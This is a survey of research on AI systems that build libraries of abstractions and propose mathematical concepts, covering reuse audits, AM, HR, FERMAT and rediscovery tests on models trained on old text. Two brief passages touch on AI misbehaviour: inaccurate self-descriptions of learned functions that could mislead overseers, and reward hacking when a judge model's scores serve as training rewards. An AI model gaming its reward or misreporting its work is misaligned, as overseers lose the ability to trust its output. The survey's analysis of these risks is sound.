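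A second experiment gives better evidence that the library helps. Grand and colleagues froze each system's final library, removed the language model, and ran the same timed search with each library. With the primitives alone, the search solved 22% of the text-editing tasks and 1% of the drawing tasks. It solved 64% and 41% with LILO's library, and 42% and 31% with DreamCoder's. Since only the library differed, the improvement must have come from the functions in it.

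Function names affected Codex's performance on text editing but not on drawing. When Codex received Stitch's functions under labels such as "fn_42", its success on text editing fell from 76% without a library to 53% with one. Descriptive names raised it to 63%, still below the result without a library. Some of the descriptions were also wrong, including one that said a function doubled a length that stayed constant. An overseer who relied on an AI system's own account of its abstractions could be misled by similar errors.

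LILO also shows how language models make it harder to judge whether an abstraction is new. Its library contained a function that matches any vowel, and the system defined consonants as letters that aren't vowels. A search over single letters would have to look through 26^5, or about 12 million, combinations to find the five vowels. The language model, Codex, could write the expression straight away because its training data included information about vowels, so the function was new relative to the primitives but not to the model.

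### The reuse audits

By 2024, several research groups had built systems in which a language model creates its own library, and had reported that this improved accuracy. Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si checked whether two of these systems reused what they stored.

The first, LEGO-Prover, converts proofs written in English into proofs for Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean. One set of processes writes the proofs, with lemmas from a library in its prompt. Another set proves new lemmas and tries to generalize old ones. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined the logs that LEGO-Prover's developers had released. The system had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 appeared in a prompt that led to a solution. Only one of these appeared word for word in two solutions. A search for the lemmas' names alone, to allow for small edits,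 found six that recurred, each only once.

They also ran a version that solved each problem in isolation, without lemmas from the others. It solved one fewer problem than the full system. The test covered only 12 problems, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from sharing lemmas.

A second audit, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), repeated the exercise with newer models, running LEGO-Prover three times on miniF2F, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. With OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, it produced 189 successful proofs from prompts containing 583 different lemmas. The model copied a lemma verbatim from its prompt in 13 solutions, so it was able to use them. But no lemma appeared verbatim in two solutions, and only one lemma name did. Even that case doesn't show reuse, because the name occurred in a faulty step that an automatic correction rule replaced,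 and it is missing from the final verified proof.

LEGO-Prover's developers had said that many lemmas serve as examples for the model to adapt, which a search for exact copies would miss, so the second audit also tested this. For each lemma and solution, the auditors calculated the share of the lemma's words they would have to delete or replace for the rest to appear in the solution in the same order. For comparison, they did the same with lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but never put in the prompt. Lemmas from the prompt were more likely than the others to closely resemble one solution, but no more likely to resemble two. By the arithmetic above, storing a library like this takes more space than it saves.

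The auditors attribute LEGO-Prover's higher scores than its competitors to its use of more computing power. The earlier comparison allowed it the same number of attempts as Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that prompts the model for an Isabelle proof directly. But each LEGO-Prover attempt uses about six times as much computing power, or 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after adjusting for this difference.

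| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

The other system, TroVE, writes Python functions to solve word problems from MATH, another set of competition problems. It generates 15 programs for each question and takes the most common answer. Five don't use the library, five create a new function, and five import a stored one. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it on 3,201 questions, it learned 15 functions. Correct solutions reused only two of them, a test for perfect squares (once) and a test for prime numbers (twice). When the researchers replaced the five importing programs with more of the other kinds, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects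 they tried.

Extra compute also explains TroVE's gains. Its developers reported 22% accuracy on MATH, compared with 12% for plain prompting. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) found that plain prompting reached 24% when given the same 15 samples per question as TroVE.

These audits are convincing evidence about the two systems but weaker evidence about language models in general. The models were small or are now old, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that MATH offers little to reuse, because its questions are varied and Python's standard libraries already contain the parts they share. They conclude that anyone who claims a system learns a library should measure reuse directly and compare the system with a baseline that uses the same amount of compute.

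### Systems of 2026 that reuse what they learn

Some later papers respond to the audits explicitly. *DreamProver* (2026) cites the LEGO-Prover finding and describes a prover that keeps merging and pruning its lemmas so that the library stays useful on future theorems. Others report how often reuse happens. *VeriBase* (2026) describes a system that writes software along with a proof that the software is correct, and stores both code and theorems. Out of 661 successes, 173 cited a stored theorem, 117 cited stored code, and 83 cited code together with its theorems. These counts exclude indirect uses, so at least a quarter of the successes drew on the library, whereas the second LEGO-Prover audit found one recurring name in 189.

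In one example from VeriBase, the system solved a task about the largest number of people in a waiting room and stored in its library a function for the maximum of a list, along with two theorems about it. A later task asked which interval to remove from a set so that the rest cover as much as possible, and the solution used the function and both theorems. The model GLM 5.2 ran out of time on this task without the library and finished in 213 seconds with it. The system did reuse what it had stored, but the maximum of a list is hardly a new concept, since DreamCoder had built it years earlier and programmers have long used it.

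Reuse tends to be uneven across both models and skills. In *SEAR* (2026), language models wrote control programs for simulated robots and saved skills as they went. In one part of the study, Anthropic's Opus reused 202 different skills 660 times, while the other models reused between 26 and 126 skills. The most popular tenth of the skills accounted for 40 to 68% of the uses, and most of the saved skills were never used. Another robotics study, *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026), tracked each tool and its later revisions as one family. Opus reused 35% of these families in later rounds, compared with 17% for Sonnet and 9% for GPT-6 Sol.

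SEAR also suggests that short trials can make a useful library look harmful. For the model Kimi-k3, having a library lowered performance by 26 points over the first seven steps of the curriculum, but raised it by 24 to 35 points from step 28 on. The gains were concentrated on tasks that a model usually failed without help. On one benchmark, the two weakest models gained 33 and 39 points on such tasks, but only 2 and 4 points on the rest.

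A high reuse rate doesn't prove that the reused material helped. *LAGO* (2026) reports that 79 to 86% of the routines its agents ran came from the library, but warns that this measures retrieval rather than the value of what the agents retrieved. A system that always fetches the nearest match will score highly even if the match is useless. Giving the library to a different model is a better test of its value. In *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash built libraries of procedures for five kinds of reasoning task, and the researchers gave them unchanged to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Although the second model had no part in writing the procedures, its accuracy on all five kinds of task was 10.7 to 32.8 points higher with them than that of an ordinary agent running on the same model.

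Functions can also be chosen for a library by criteria other than how much they shorten programs. In *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning*, Regehr, Briles and colleagues (2026) judge a function by how much adding it would improve a collection of programs. They ran their tool, GrowLibm, on PROJ, a widely used library for map projections. The expression log((1 + x)/(1 − x)) appears in at least eight lines of PROJ's code, sometimes with the fraction upside down, and standard arithmetic computes it inaccurately when x is near zero. GrowLibm identifies the variants as one function and recommends that an expert write a careful version. It doesn't recommend e·sin(φ), which is also in the code, because computers already calculate it accurately enough. Expert versions of two recommended functions raised the accuracy of one PROJ calculation from 56.0% to 93.5%.

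A pure compression measure could have ranked either expression higher, depending on how often each occurred. GrowLibm's criterion is closer to what people mean by a useful concept, but it needs a reliable way to estimate the benefit, which exists for numerical code but not for most subjects. The expression it recommended was new to PROJ but not to numerical experts, since an influential mathematics library already computed it as a step in its logarithm function.

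### Compressing tasks that haven't arrived yet

Stitch and DreamCoder choose functions by how much they shorten existing programs. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people instead choose abstractions by how much they will shorten future solutions, a strategy the paper calls prospective compression.

Participants recreated black-and-white patterns on a 10 by 10 grid. They started with a few simple shapes and seven operations, such as adding two patterns, subtracting one from another, reflecting and inverting. At any point they could save an intermediate pattern as a "helper" and use it in later tasks. The two experiments had 30 people each and differed in how the sequence of patterns was organised.

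- In the first, each of the 14 patterns was an earlier pattern plus one more operation and a simple shape. Saving finished patterns works well here, so a learner who compresses the past will do fine.
- In the second, the 16 patterns came in groups of four. Each pattern in a group combined the same hidden piece with a simple shape in a different way. The researchers made sure that no pattern in a group offered a shortcut to another, so the helper worth saving was the hidden piece.

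The measure they used multiplies a helper's size by the number of solutions that contain it, and subtracts nothing for storing the helper. Suppose the hidden piece has four nodes, and the first pattern in the group adds a simple shape to it, for a total of six. After the first task, the finished pattern scores 6 × 1 = 6 and the hidden piece scores 4 × 1 = 4, so a learner who considers only past tasks will save the finished pattern. By the end of the group, four solutions contain the hidden piece, which now scores 4 × 4 = 16, while the finished pattern still scores 6. To save the hidden piece after the first task, a learner has to guess what later tasks will need.

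People completed 92% of the patterns in the first experiment and 82% in the second, and all but two of the 60 saved at least one helper. On patterns they built correctly, they took an average of 3.93 steps in the first experiment, compared with 8.64 for a program written only in primitives, and 4.51 compared with 9.56 in the second. As the experiments went on, the primitive-only programs grew longer, but people's step counts stayed roughly flat. This shows that the helpers reduced work, but not that people chose them with the future in mind, since a learner who compresses past solutions also saves steps.

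The evidence for that comes from comparing people with computer models. One, a retrospective model based on DreamCoder's principle, kept the helpers that best compressed the tasks so far. Two others used GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting to write programs and helpers, one with a record of earlier tasks and solutions and one without. The researchers scored each set of helpers by how well it compressed the whole sequence, including tasks still to come, and calculated the score a learner with perfect hindsight would get. In the first experiment, both people and the retrospective model came close to that score. In the second, people stayed close while the retrospective model fell behind. People beat both versions of GPT-5.2 in both experiments. GPT-5.2 tended to save regular geometric shapes, only some of which people also saved, and it kept smaller libraries.

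The results have several limitations. The human score is based on the helpers that participants created most often. This filters out individual mistakes, so the score describes the group better than it describes any one person. Hernandez Cano and colleagues didn't build a model that predicts future tasks, so they infer prospective compression from the failure of the alternatives they tried. People might instead prefer, for instance, to save pieces that look easy to combine. The researchers chose GPT-5.2 at low reasoning because it was the least capable setting that could complete the tasks, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

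Still, the second experiment exposes a gap in the usual way of testing libraries. Bowers and colleagues held out a random fifth of their programs, so the held-out programs resembled the rest and retrospective compression was bound to do well. A stricter test would freeze a library partway through a sequence of tasks and score it on later tasks that differ from the earlier ones in a way the earlier ones suggest. A system that had only summarised the earlier tasks would do worse than one that had worked out how the tasks were changing. The test would also be fairer to good concepts that don't seem useful at first, such as Euler's count of landmasses with an odd number of bridges when Königsberg was the only case.

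Evaluators shouldn't expect a system to always choose the best helper. Hernandez Cano and colleagues proved that finding the single best helper is NP-complete, even in a very simplified setting where every program is a flat list of symbols and all the tasks are already known. Unless P equals NP, no method can do this efficiently in every case.

### Who chose the primitives and the tasks?

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose both the starting functions and the problems. Grand and colleagues explain that choosing the functions takes expertise, because hard tasks may be impossible if a key function is missing, and the search becomes unmanageable if there are too many. Bundy's remark that the human programmer has usually done the hard part therefore applies here.

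In the physics experiment, DreamCoder built vector algebra from simple list functions without being told to. But the data for each law came as numbers for quantities that physicists had already identified as relevant, so the system didn't have to come up with the idea of electric charge or notice that charge mattered. Physicists had also written the laws on those revision sheets in terms of vectors, so finding vectors was bound to help with a set of 60 such laws. Finding the hidden pieces in the pattern experiment was bound to help too, because the researchers had deliberately put them there.

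Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that they had built in ingredients known to be useful. They argued that learning from almost nothing is a poor route to AI, given that rebuilding basic list functions that way took a year of processor time. Their choice was sensible engineering, but the results show only that a system can recover a useful abstraction when the primitives can express it and the tasks reward it. They don't show how often a system would find a useful abstraction that no one had planned for.

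It is hard to design an experiment that avoids this problem. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues propose an artificial set of tasks built from a known library, so that if a system reuses nothing, the dataset can't be the reason. But whoever makes such a set has to decide in advance which abstractions are worth finding. Real material such as PROJ's code has repeated structure that no experimenter put there, but it has no list of correct abstractions, so someone has to judge whether the ones the system found are worth having. Artificial tasks are therefore better for detecting that a system can't form abstractions, and real ones for finding out whether it forms any that people would want.

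## Programs that propose their own mathematical concepts

A library-learning system keeps an abstraction because it helps with tasks that somebody has set. A few programs have no set tasks and instead start from some definitions, generate more, and use a measure of interest to choose which ones to develop. The experimenter can't have picked tasks to reward a particular concept, but it matters even more what the starting language makes easy to express and where the measure of interest came from.

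### How AM got from sets to primes

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, the best-known early program of this kind, for his doctoral thesis at Stanford (Lenat, 1976). AM starts with 115 simple concepts about sets, lists and operations, such as equality and deletion, and has no information about numbers or proof. Each concept is a record with about 25 slots for details such as its definition, examples and worth, and most slots start blank.

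AM keeps a list of small tasks, such as finding examples of the union of two sets, and always runs the one with the best supporting reasons. About 250 hand-written heuristics, or rules of thumb, add tasks to the list, build new concepts from old ones and estimate how interesting each concept is. For example, one rule is to try a weaker version of a test if ten times as many things fail it as pass it.

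The thesis chapter *Results* (1976) lists the tasks from one good run. The main steps to prime numbers were these.

1. AM looked for examples of equal objects and found few, so it weakened the definition of equality. One of the weaker versions meant "same size".
2. A rule called Canonize looked for a standard representative of all the collections of one size. It replaced every element with the symbol T, so any collection of three things became T, T, T. The user renamed these collections "numbers".
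3. AM restricted its operations on collections to numbers. Joining two collections became addition, and repeated addition was one of several routes to multiplication.
4. Running multiplication backwards gave all the ways to factorise a number. Merging the factors gave its divisors.
5. AM grouped numbers by how many divisors they had. It found no number with zero divisors and only one number with a single divisor, so it lowered the worth of both groups. It found plenty with exactly two, the primes, and raised the worth of that group. It raised it again when the square roots of numbers with three divisors all turned out to be prime.

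AM then noticed that every number it tried had exactly one factorisation into primes. It could not prove this or anything else.

Lenat's chapter *Evaluating AM* (1978) counts about 200 new concepts created by AM. Around 130 were reasonable to explore, and about two dozen of those were significant. The other 60 or 70 were "real losers". One of these tested whether two things were equal and inserted the answer, true or false, into a third thing. AM also composed the operation "compose" with itself, then did the same to the result.

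Lenat counted an idea as new only if neither the program's author nor its user had known it, since either could have unintentionally steered AM towards it. Two ideas met this test. The first was the set of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same set in 1915. The second was that any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles that each measure a prime number of degrees (counting 0 and 1 as prime). Lenat wrote in his thesis that AM discovered no mathematics new to humanity purely on its own, but in the evaluation chapter he credited it with a couple of such ideas.

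### The dispute over AM

In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls being dismissive when Lenat described AM's theorems in the early 1980s, and asking, "What did you put in? What did you get out?" These questions were hard to answer from the published account. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program to illustrate a wider problem in AI research, where people built large, impressive programs without stating clearly what theory the programs embodied. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure".

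Lenat agreed with their general point and with many of their specific ones. The thesis lists about 240 rules, but the program had only about 150, because Lenat had merged several printed rules into larger blocks of code. He maintained that the thesis described AM's control structure correctly. He also said that a fundamental source of AM's power was that it wrote and tested tiny programs in Lisp, the language in which he wrote AM.

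The user's contribution is also hard to determine. Lenat says the reported discoveries came from unguided runs, and that guidance would only have made AM two or three times faster. But the task list shows that AM needed the user to supply efficient methods for square roots, factorisations and divisors. The user also supplied names that may have made AM's results look deeper than they were. For example, AM observed that every even number it tried was a sum of primes, and the user named this "Goldbach's conjecture". The real conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The task list doesn't limit how many primes AM could add, and without a limit the statement is trivial, because every even number above 2 is a sum of 2s. A footnote mentions two primes, so the list may have left the restriction out.

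Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, makes a similar complaint about numbers, based on a partial reimplementation of AM. AM's Canonize rule produced strings of Ts, and Lenat himself connected them with quantity by calling them numbers. The rule could recognise only a handful of ways to group lists, all based on simple changes such as adding or reordering elements. It also couldn't work on the concepts it produced, and AM used it only once, for the step from collections to numbers.

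The most important criticism came from Lenat himself. He first blamed AM's eventual failure on its inability to invent new heuristics for the fields it opened up. He then built a successor, Eurisko, that mutated heuristics in the same ways, but nearly all the results were useless. By 1983 Lenat had concluded in *EURISKO* that AM worked only because of a "deep relationship between LISP and Mathematics", and he and Brown gave the same explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM mutated short Lisp programs, and a small change to the Lisp program for one mathematical concept often gives the program for another.

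AM's step from equality to size shows how this works. Lenat supplied a Lisp definition of equality that compares the first elements of two lists, then applies the same test to the rest of each list. Deleting just the comparison of first elements leaves a program that checks only whether both lists run out at the same time, which tests whether they have the same length. Deleting the other half instead leaves a test of whether they have the same first element, which is another concept AM produced.

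The heuristics still had some value. When Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive there and arrived at parallel lines and similar triangles, though again by weakening definitions of equality. Eurisko is better evidence that a person had done much of the work in advance. Mutations that had worked on mathematical concepts stopped working on heuristics, until Lenat designed a new language in which small changes to a heuristic usually made sense.

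Evaluators should therefore check how close a new concept was to the starting language before they credit a system with inventing it. They can apply the system's rules at random and count how often the concept appears. They can also rewrite the starting definitions in an equivalent form and see whether the system still finds the concept. For a system that uses a language model, the starting material includes the model's training data, as LILO's vowel function showed.

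### HR and the refactorable numbers

HR, which Simon Colton developed with Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh in the late 1990s, replaced AM's many heuristics with a small set of general production rules for turning old concepts into new ones. One rule counts things and another combines two conditions. Colton's best-known example of a new concept is the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. Colton published the concept in 1999 as a machine invention, and Joshua Zelinsky later proved further results about it.

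But Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had already defined the same numbers in 1990, under the name "tau numbers". So the main concepts used to showcase AM and HR were new to the programs' developers, but other mathematicians had defined them earlier. This is some evidence that the programs can find worthwhile concepts, since mathematicians had independently thought the same ones worth defining. It also shows that a concept being new to a system's developers is not enough to establish that it is new to mathematics.

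### FERMAT and EvoAbstract

Lenat and Colton wrote their measures of interestingness by hand. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to learn one automatically. They first built FERMAT, a three-part environment for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

- State: a graph of all the definitions, conjectures and theorems so far, with links that show which were used to make which.
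- Actions: nine rules that produce definitions, four that produce conjectures, and attempts to prove or disprove a conjecture with an automatic prover. For instance, the rule "exists" turns "x times z equals y" into "there is a z such that x times z equals y", which means that x divides y.
- Reward: 1 point for each new item that appears on a fixed list of known mathematics, and 0 for anything else. The number theory list has 180 items from a textbook. The other list has 67 items about a finite field with 27 elements, a small number system in which it is possible to add, subtract, multiply and divide.

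Most actions earn no reward, so the program decides which concepts to build on using a short Python function that scores how interesting an item is, given the current graph. EvoAbstract searches for a good function by evolution. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini is prompted with some high-scoring functions and writes variations on them. Each new function guides several runs in FERMAT, and its fitness is the average reward. Every eight rounds, the language model also picks out useful pieces of the best functions and stores them in a library for later rounds, much as DreamCoder does with its solutions.

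The table gives the average number of listed items found in a 60-second run. The HR column shows the best of five measures that Tsoukalas and colleagues copied from HR. This measure favours concepts that took few steps to build. The GPT-4o column shows the best of 64 functions that the model wrote without evolution.

| Starting concepts | Random actions | Best HR measure | Best GPT-4o function | Evolved, no library | Evolved with library (EvoAbstract) |
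|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, successor, equality | 4.7 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| Basic arithmetic | 4.4 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 22.4 | 24.0 |
| Field with 27 elements | 2.3 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 11.3 | 9.8 |

Evolution clearly helped, but the library of stored pieces did not reliably help. It sped up early progress in two of the three settings, but Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the model then kept reusing the same pieces and stopped producing varied functions. The library came out ahead in only one setting, and its lead of 1.6 items was small compared with the standard deviation of 10.5 across four runs.

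The random column provides a baseline that AM lacked. When the search started from zero, successor and equality, random use of the production rules found almost half as many items as the best evolved functions, so the rules themselves account for much of that result. In the other two settings, random actions found only about a fifth as many, which is better evidence that the learned measure mattered. GPT-4o's knowledge of mathematics doesn't explain the gains, since its functions did only slightly better than random on average.

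All the concepts that earned a reward were already known, because the lists contain only known concepts. A valuable concept missing from the textbook would have scored zero. Starting from zero, successor and equality, the system built addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors. Starting from arithmetic, it also reached powers and primes. The same lists were used to select the functions and to score them, so the results don't show whether a function that works on one part of mathematics would identify good concepts in another.

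FERMAT also had trouble building on its successes. By the time it reached primes, its graph was so large that useful actions involving primes were hard to find among the others. It produced few of the listed conjectures, and the best functions scored equality too highly, which led to many redundant statements.

### What mathematicians single out

A textbook list is a crude record of what people find interesting. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) uses choices that mathematicians made for their own purposes in Mathlib, the main Lean library. Contributors marked 3,205 theorems as the main results of their files. Other theorems appear on curated lists, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems, or have names, such as "Fermat's little theorem".

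Gangloff compared two ways of predicting these choices. One combines measurable features of a theorem, such as the length of its statement and the length of the chain of earlier results its proof depends on. The other asks a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, how significant the theorem would seem to mathematicians. The table shows how often each method ranks a theorem that people singled out above one they didn't from the same subfield, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

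| Method | Main result | On a curated list | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| All features | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Language model, shown the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Features and model combined | 81% | 87% | 84% |

The ratio in the first row is closely related to the efficiency measure E(P), so E(P) probably captures part of what people value but misses much of it. When the model could also read the proof, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists. Gangloff attributes the lead on curated lists to the model's knowledge of which results people usually teach and survey. Memory of particular papers doesn't seem to explain the model's judgements, since it did better on papers posted after its release than on older ones.

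People's choices were also surprisingly uniform. A single set of feature weights kept 91 to 99% of the predictive signal for all three kinds of choice, and giving each subfield its own weights didn't improve the predictions.

The results are much weaker for definitions, which matter most for conceptual invention. Mathlib's contributors marked 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main ones. The features ranked a main definition above another definition 61% of the time, compared with 55% for the language model. The best predictor, at 68%, was how much later work used the definition. For theorems, adding later use to the other features did not improve predictions.

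These figures may not apply to programs that generate concepts. Qwen2.5-32B dates from 2024, and a current model might judge better. On the other hand, somebody had already thought everything in Mathlib worth writing down, whereas a program like AM has to sort through a lot of junk. Gangloff tested something closer to AM's task by mixing real theorems with dull variants written by a language model. After Gangloff removed clues from the surrounding text, the features identified the real theorem 33% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared on kinds of variant not used in training.

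### Ten criteria for autonomous discovery

Barkeshli and colleagues propose ten criteria for a system that discovers mathematics on its own. They asked three AI models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.4 Pro, to rate several systems against these criteria. The table shows how many of the three rated FERMAT as fully meeting each criterion. All its other ratings were "partial".

| Criterion | Full marks for FERMAT |
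|---|---|
| 1. Works in an open-ended language that can express new theorems, proofs and concepts | 1 of 3 |
| 2. Produces proofs that others can verify | 2 of 3 |
| 3. Can tell whether a theorem is new, meaning hard to prove from what it already knows | 0 of 3 |
| 4. Proposes new theorems and proves them | 2 of 3 |
| 5. Proposes new definitions | 3 of 3 |
| 6. Selects a small number of its proposals as discoveries | 3 of 3 |
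| 7. Gives reasons for the selection, such as a high E(P) or U(A) | 2 of 3 |
| 8. Produces a research programme as well as proofs | 0 of 3 |
| 9. Has its choices validated by independent criteria | 2 of 3 |
| 10. Keeps making discoveries when it runs in a loop on its own output | 1 of 3 |

These ratings are rough. The three models each gave a different answer on whether AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs, proposes new definitions. Barkeshli and colleagues' own table also contradicts their statement that FERMAT scores highest on every criterion. AlphaEvolve scores higher on validation, and Minimo, a system that invents conjectures and tries to prove them but cannot add definitions, scores higher on proofs.

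Systems of late 2026 clearly meet the first two criteria, since language models have written Lean proofs of famous problems. They can also state new theorems and definitions in Lean, so the fourth and fifth are no longer much of an obstacle. The sixth and seventh are easy to satisfy nominally, because any scoring function selects something and supplies a reason. The selection may still be poor, and Gangloff's results suggest that it is hard to judge a definition before anyone has used it.

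None of the systems in the comparison got full marks from any of the models on the tenth criterion, producing a research programme. This is probably the most demanding test of conceptual invention, because each new concept has to be good enough to build on. By Lenat's count, AM advanced two levels, from sets to numbers and from numbers to primes and divisibility, then stalled because it had no rules for writing new heuristics. FERMAT's production rules are fixed too, and Tsoukalas and colleagues describe getting a system to write its own rules as an open problem.

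## Rediscovery tests that withhold later knowledge

Mathematicians had already defined the main concepts used to showcase AM and HR, but neither program had access to their papers. The matches are informative because a program can't recall an idea it was never given. A rediscovery test creates this situation deliberately. An evaluator chooses a known discovery, finds or trains a system whose training data don't contain it, supplies what people knew before it, and checks whether the system makes the discovery.

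A system that passes a rediscovery test without having seen the answer can't have recalled it, but it may have recombined known results. Some discoveries needed a new concept and others joined two published results, so what a pass shows depends on the discovery. A pass also shows only that the idea was new to the system, which Boden calls P-creativity. If the answer was in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination, the system may have recalled it.

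### The Einstein Test

In *The Einstein Test* (2025), Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld proposed using discoveries such as relativity to test AI systems. By May 2026 they had worked out a fuller procedure with the computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone.

1. The developers give a testing team the system's architecture, specification and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough that the system hasn't seen, and assembles a dataset of everything people knew up to that point and nothing later. The system may train on this dataset and consult it during the test, but it gets no other outside knowledge.
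3. The testing team explains the problems that scientists of the time could not solve.
4. A team of experts acts as research assistant. If the system requests an experiment that was possible at the time, the team supplies the data. If the experiment was not possible, the system can design another approach, and the team carries it out.
5. The system runs until it announces a solution, insists on a wrong one, or gives up.

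The system succeeds if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or supersedes it. The proposal does not specify how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce, or how much time and computing power it gets.

The third step, writing the problem statement, is the hardest to do fairly. Anyone who writes it today knows which facts turned out to matter, and can give the answer away by mentioning them. The five researchers warn against this "guiding hand", but their own example shows how hard it is to avoid. For special relativity, they suggest challenging the system to explain time dilation (the slowing of moving clocks) or the behaviour of light. Time dilation is a consequence of Einstein's theory that nobody had observed in 1905, so a system asked to explain it already has part of the solution.

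The rule for success also doesn't specify whether judges should compare equations or concepts, and they would have to decide this in advance. A system that got as far as Poincaré had by June 1905 might pass a check of its equations, even though it would lack Einstein's concept of simultaneity.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a version for general relativity at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds the theory that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis considers this a test of general intelligence in AI. But the choice of year matters, because Einstein had already published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. This principle is the "jump" that Zahavy thinks language models cannot make. A model trained on a complete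 library from 1911 could read about the principle and would only have to find the later steps, such as the idea that gravity is the curvature of spacetime. A cutoff of 1906 would test the jump as well.

### Models trained on old text

Several people have begun building the models that such tests need. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics or relativity. It has about 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and learned from about 22 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hla also released GPT-1905, a related model with a later cutoff that learned from about 40 billion tokens of digitised books and newspapers.

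The journalist Zhang Jiaxin (张佳欣, 2026) describes Hla's test in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a feature in *Nature*. Hla gave the pre-1900 model descriptions of effects that physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. In one answer the model proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in quanta. But the model did nothing further with the idea, and it failed in most attempts, producing plausible period language with little sign that it related one phenomenon to another.

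Even the good answer is hard to interpret. The physicist George Stokes had described X-rays in 1897 as a succession of independent pulses in the ether, so the model may have applied to light a description of X-rays in its training data. That would still be sensible, but it would be recombination. For gravity, Hla supplied the thought experiment about an accelerating elevator. Any success there is therefore weaker evidence of invention, because according to Zahavy, thinking of the elevator was the difficult part.

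Hla has raised similar doubts. Some prompts listed the assumptions that later physics overturned. If a physicist of 1900 could have questioned any of 50 assumptions, a prompt that names the three later overturned removes most of the search. Hla also used a modern model to judge the answers. Because that model was trained on the later physics, it can pick out the one lucky sentence in a thousand or read a vague phrase as a correct theory. If its scores are also used as training rewards, the model being trained may learn to write whatever scores well, whether or not the physics is sound, which is called reward hacking.

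Talkie, a larger model of the same kind, has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. They chose the end of 1930 because works of that age are out of copyright in the United States. They suggest testing whether such a model can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper on computation and Chester Carlson's 1942 xerography patent, but report no results on any of the three.

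The nearest thing to a result is a programming test. Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so Talkie can't have read any code. Levine and colleagues showed a series of models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python functions and gave each model 100 attempts at writing new ones. The share of problems solved was small but rose slowly with model size. All the correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In the best case, the model was shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. The test does show that a model can do something useful with a notation absent from its training data, although the example supplied nearly all of the program.

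### What a small model's failure shows

These results are very weak evidence that language models can't make discoveries. Suppose a model the size of Hla's would miss relativity 99 times in 100 even if much larger language models could find it, and every time if no language model could. Its failure then shifts the odds toward the second view by a factor of 100/99, or about 1%.

The better comparison is with a modern model of equal size. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same design and amount of training computation, but trained it on text from the web. Talkie did about as well as the twin on basic language and number tasks but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. They didn't use the twin in a rediscovery test, but an evaluator could. If the twin can't derive general relativity's consequences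 even though its training text covers the theory, then the old model's failure to invent the theory can't be attributed to withheld knowledge, because both models are weak at physics.

Old text also puts a model at a disadvantage in ways unrelated to invention. Conventional software makes many errors when scanning old pages. In one of Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on such scans achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computation, or about 70% after simple cleaning. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that modern wording strongly affects how well historical models do on benchmarks. A model may therefore fail a question about light written in the English of 2026 that it could have answered in the English of 1900.

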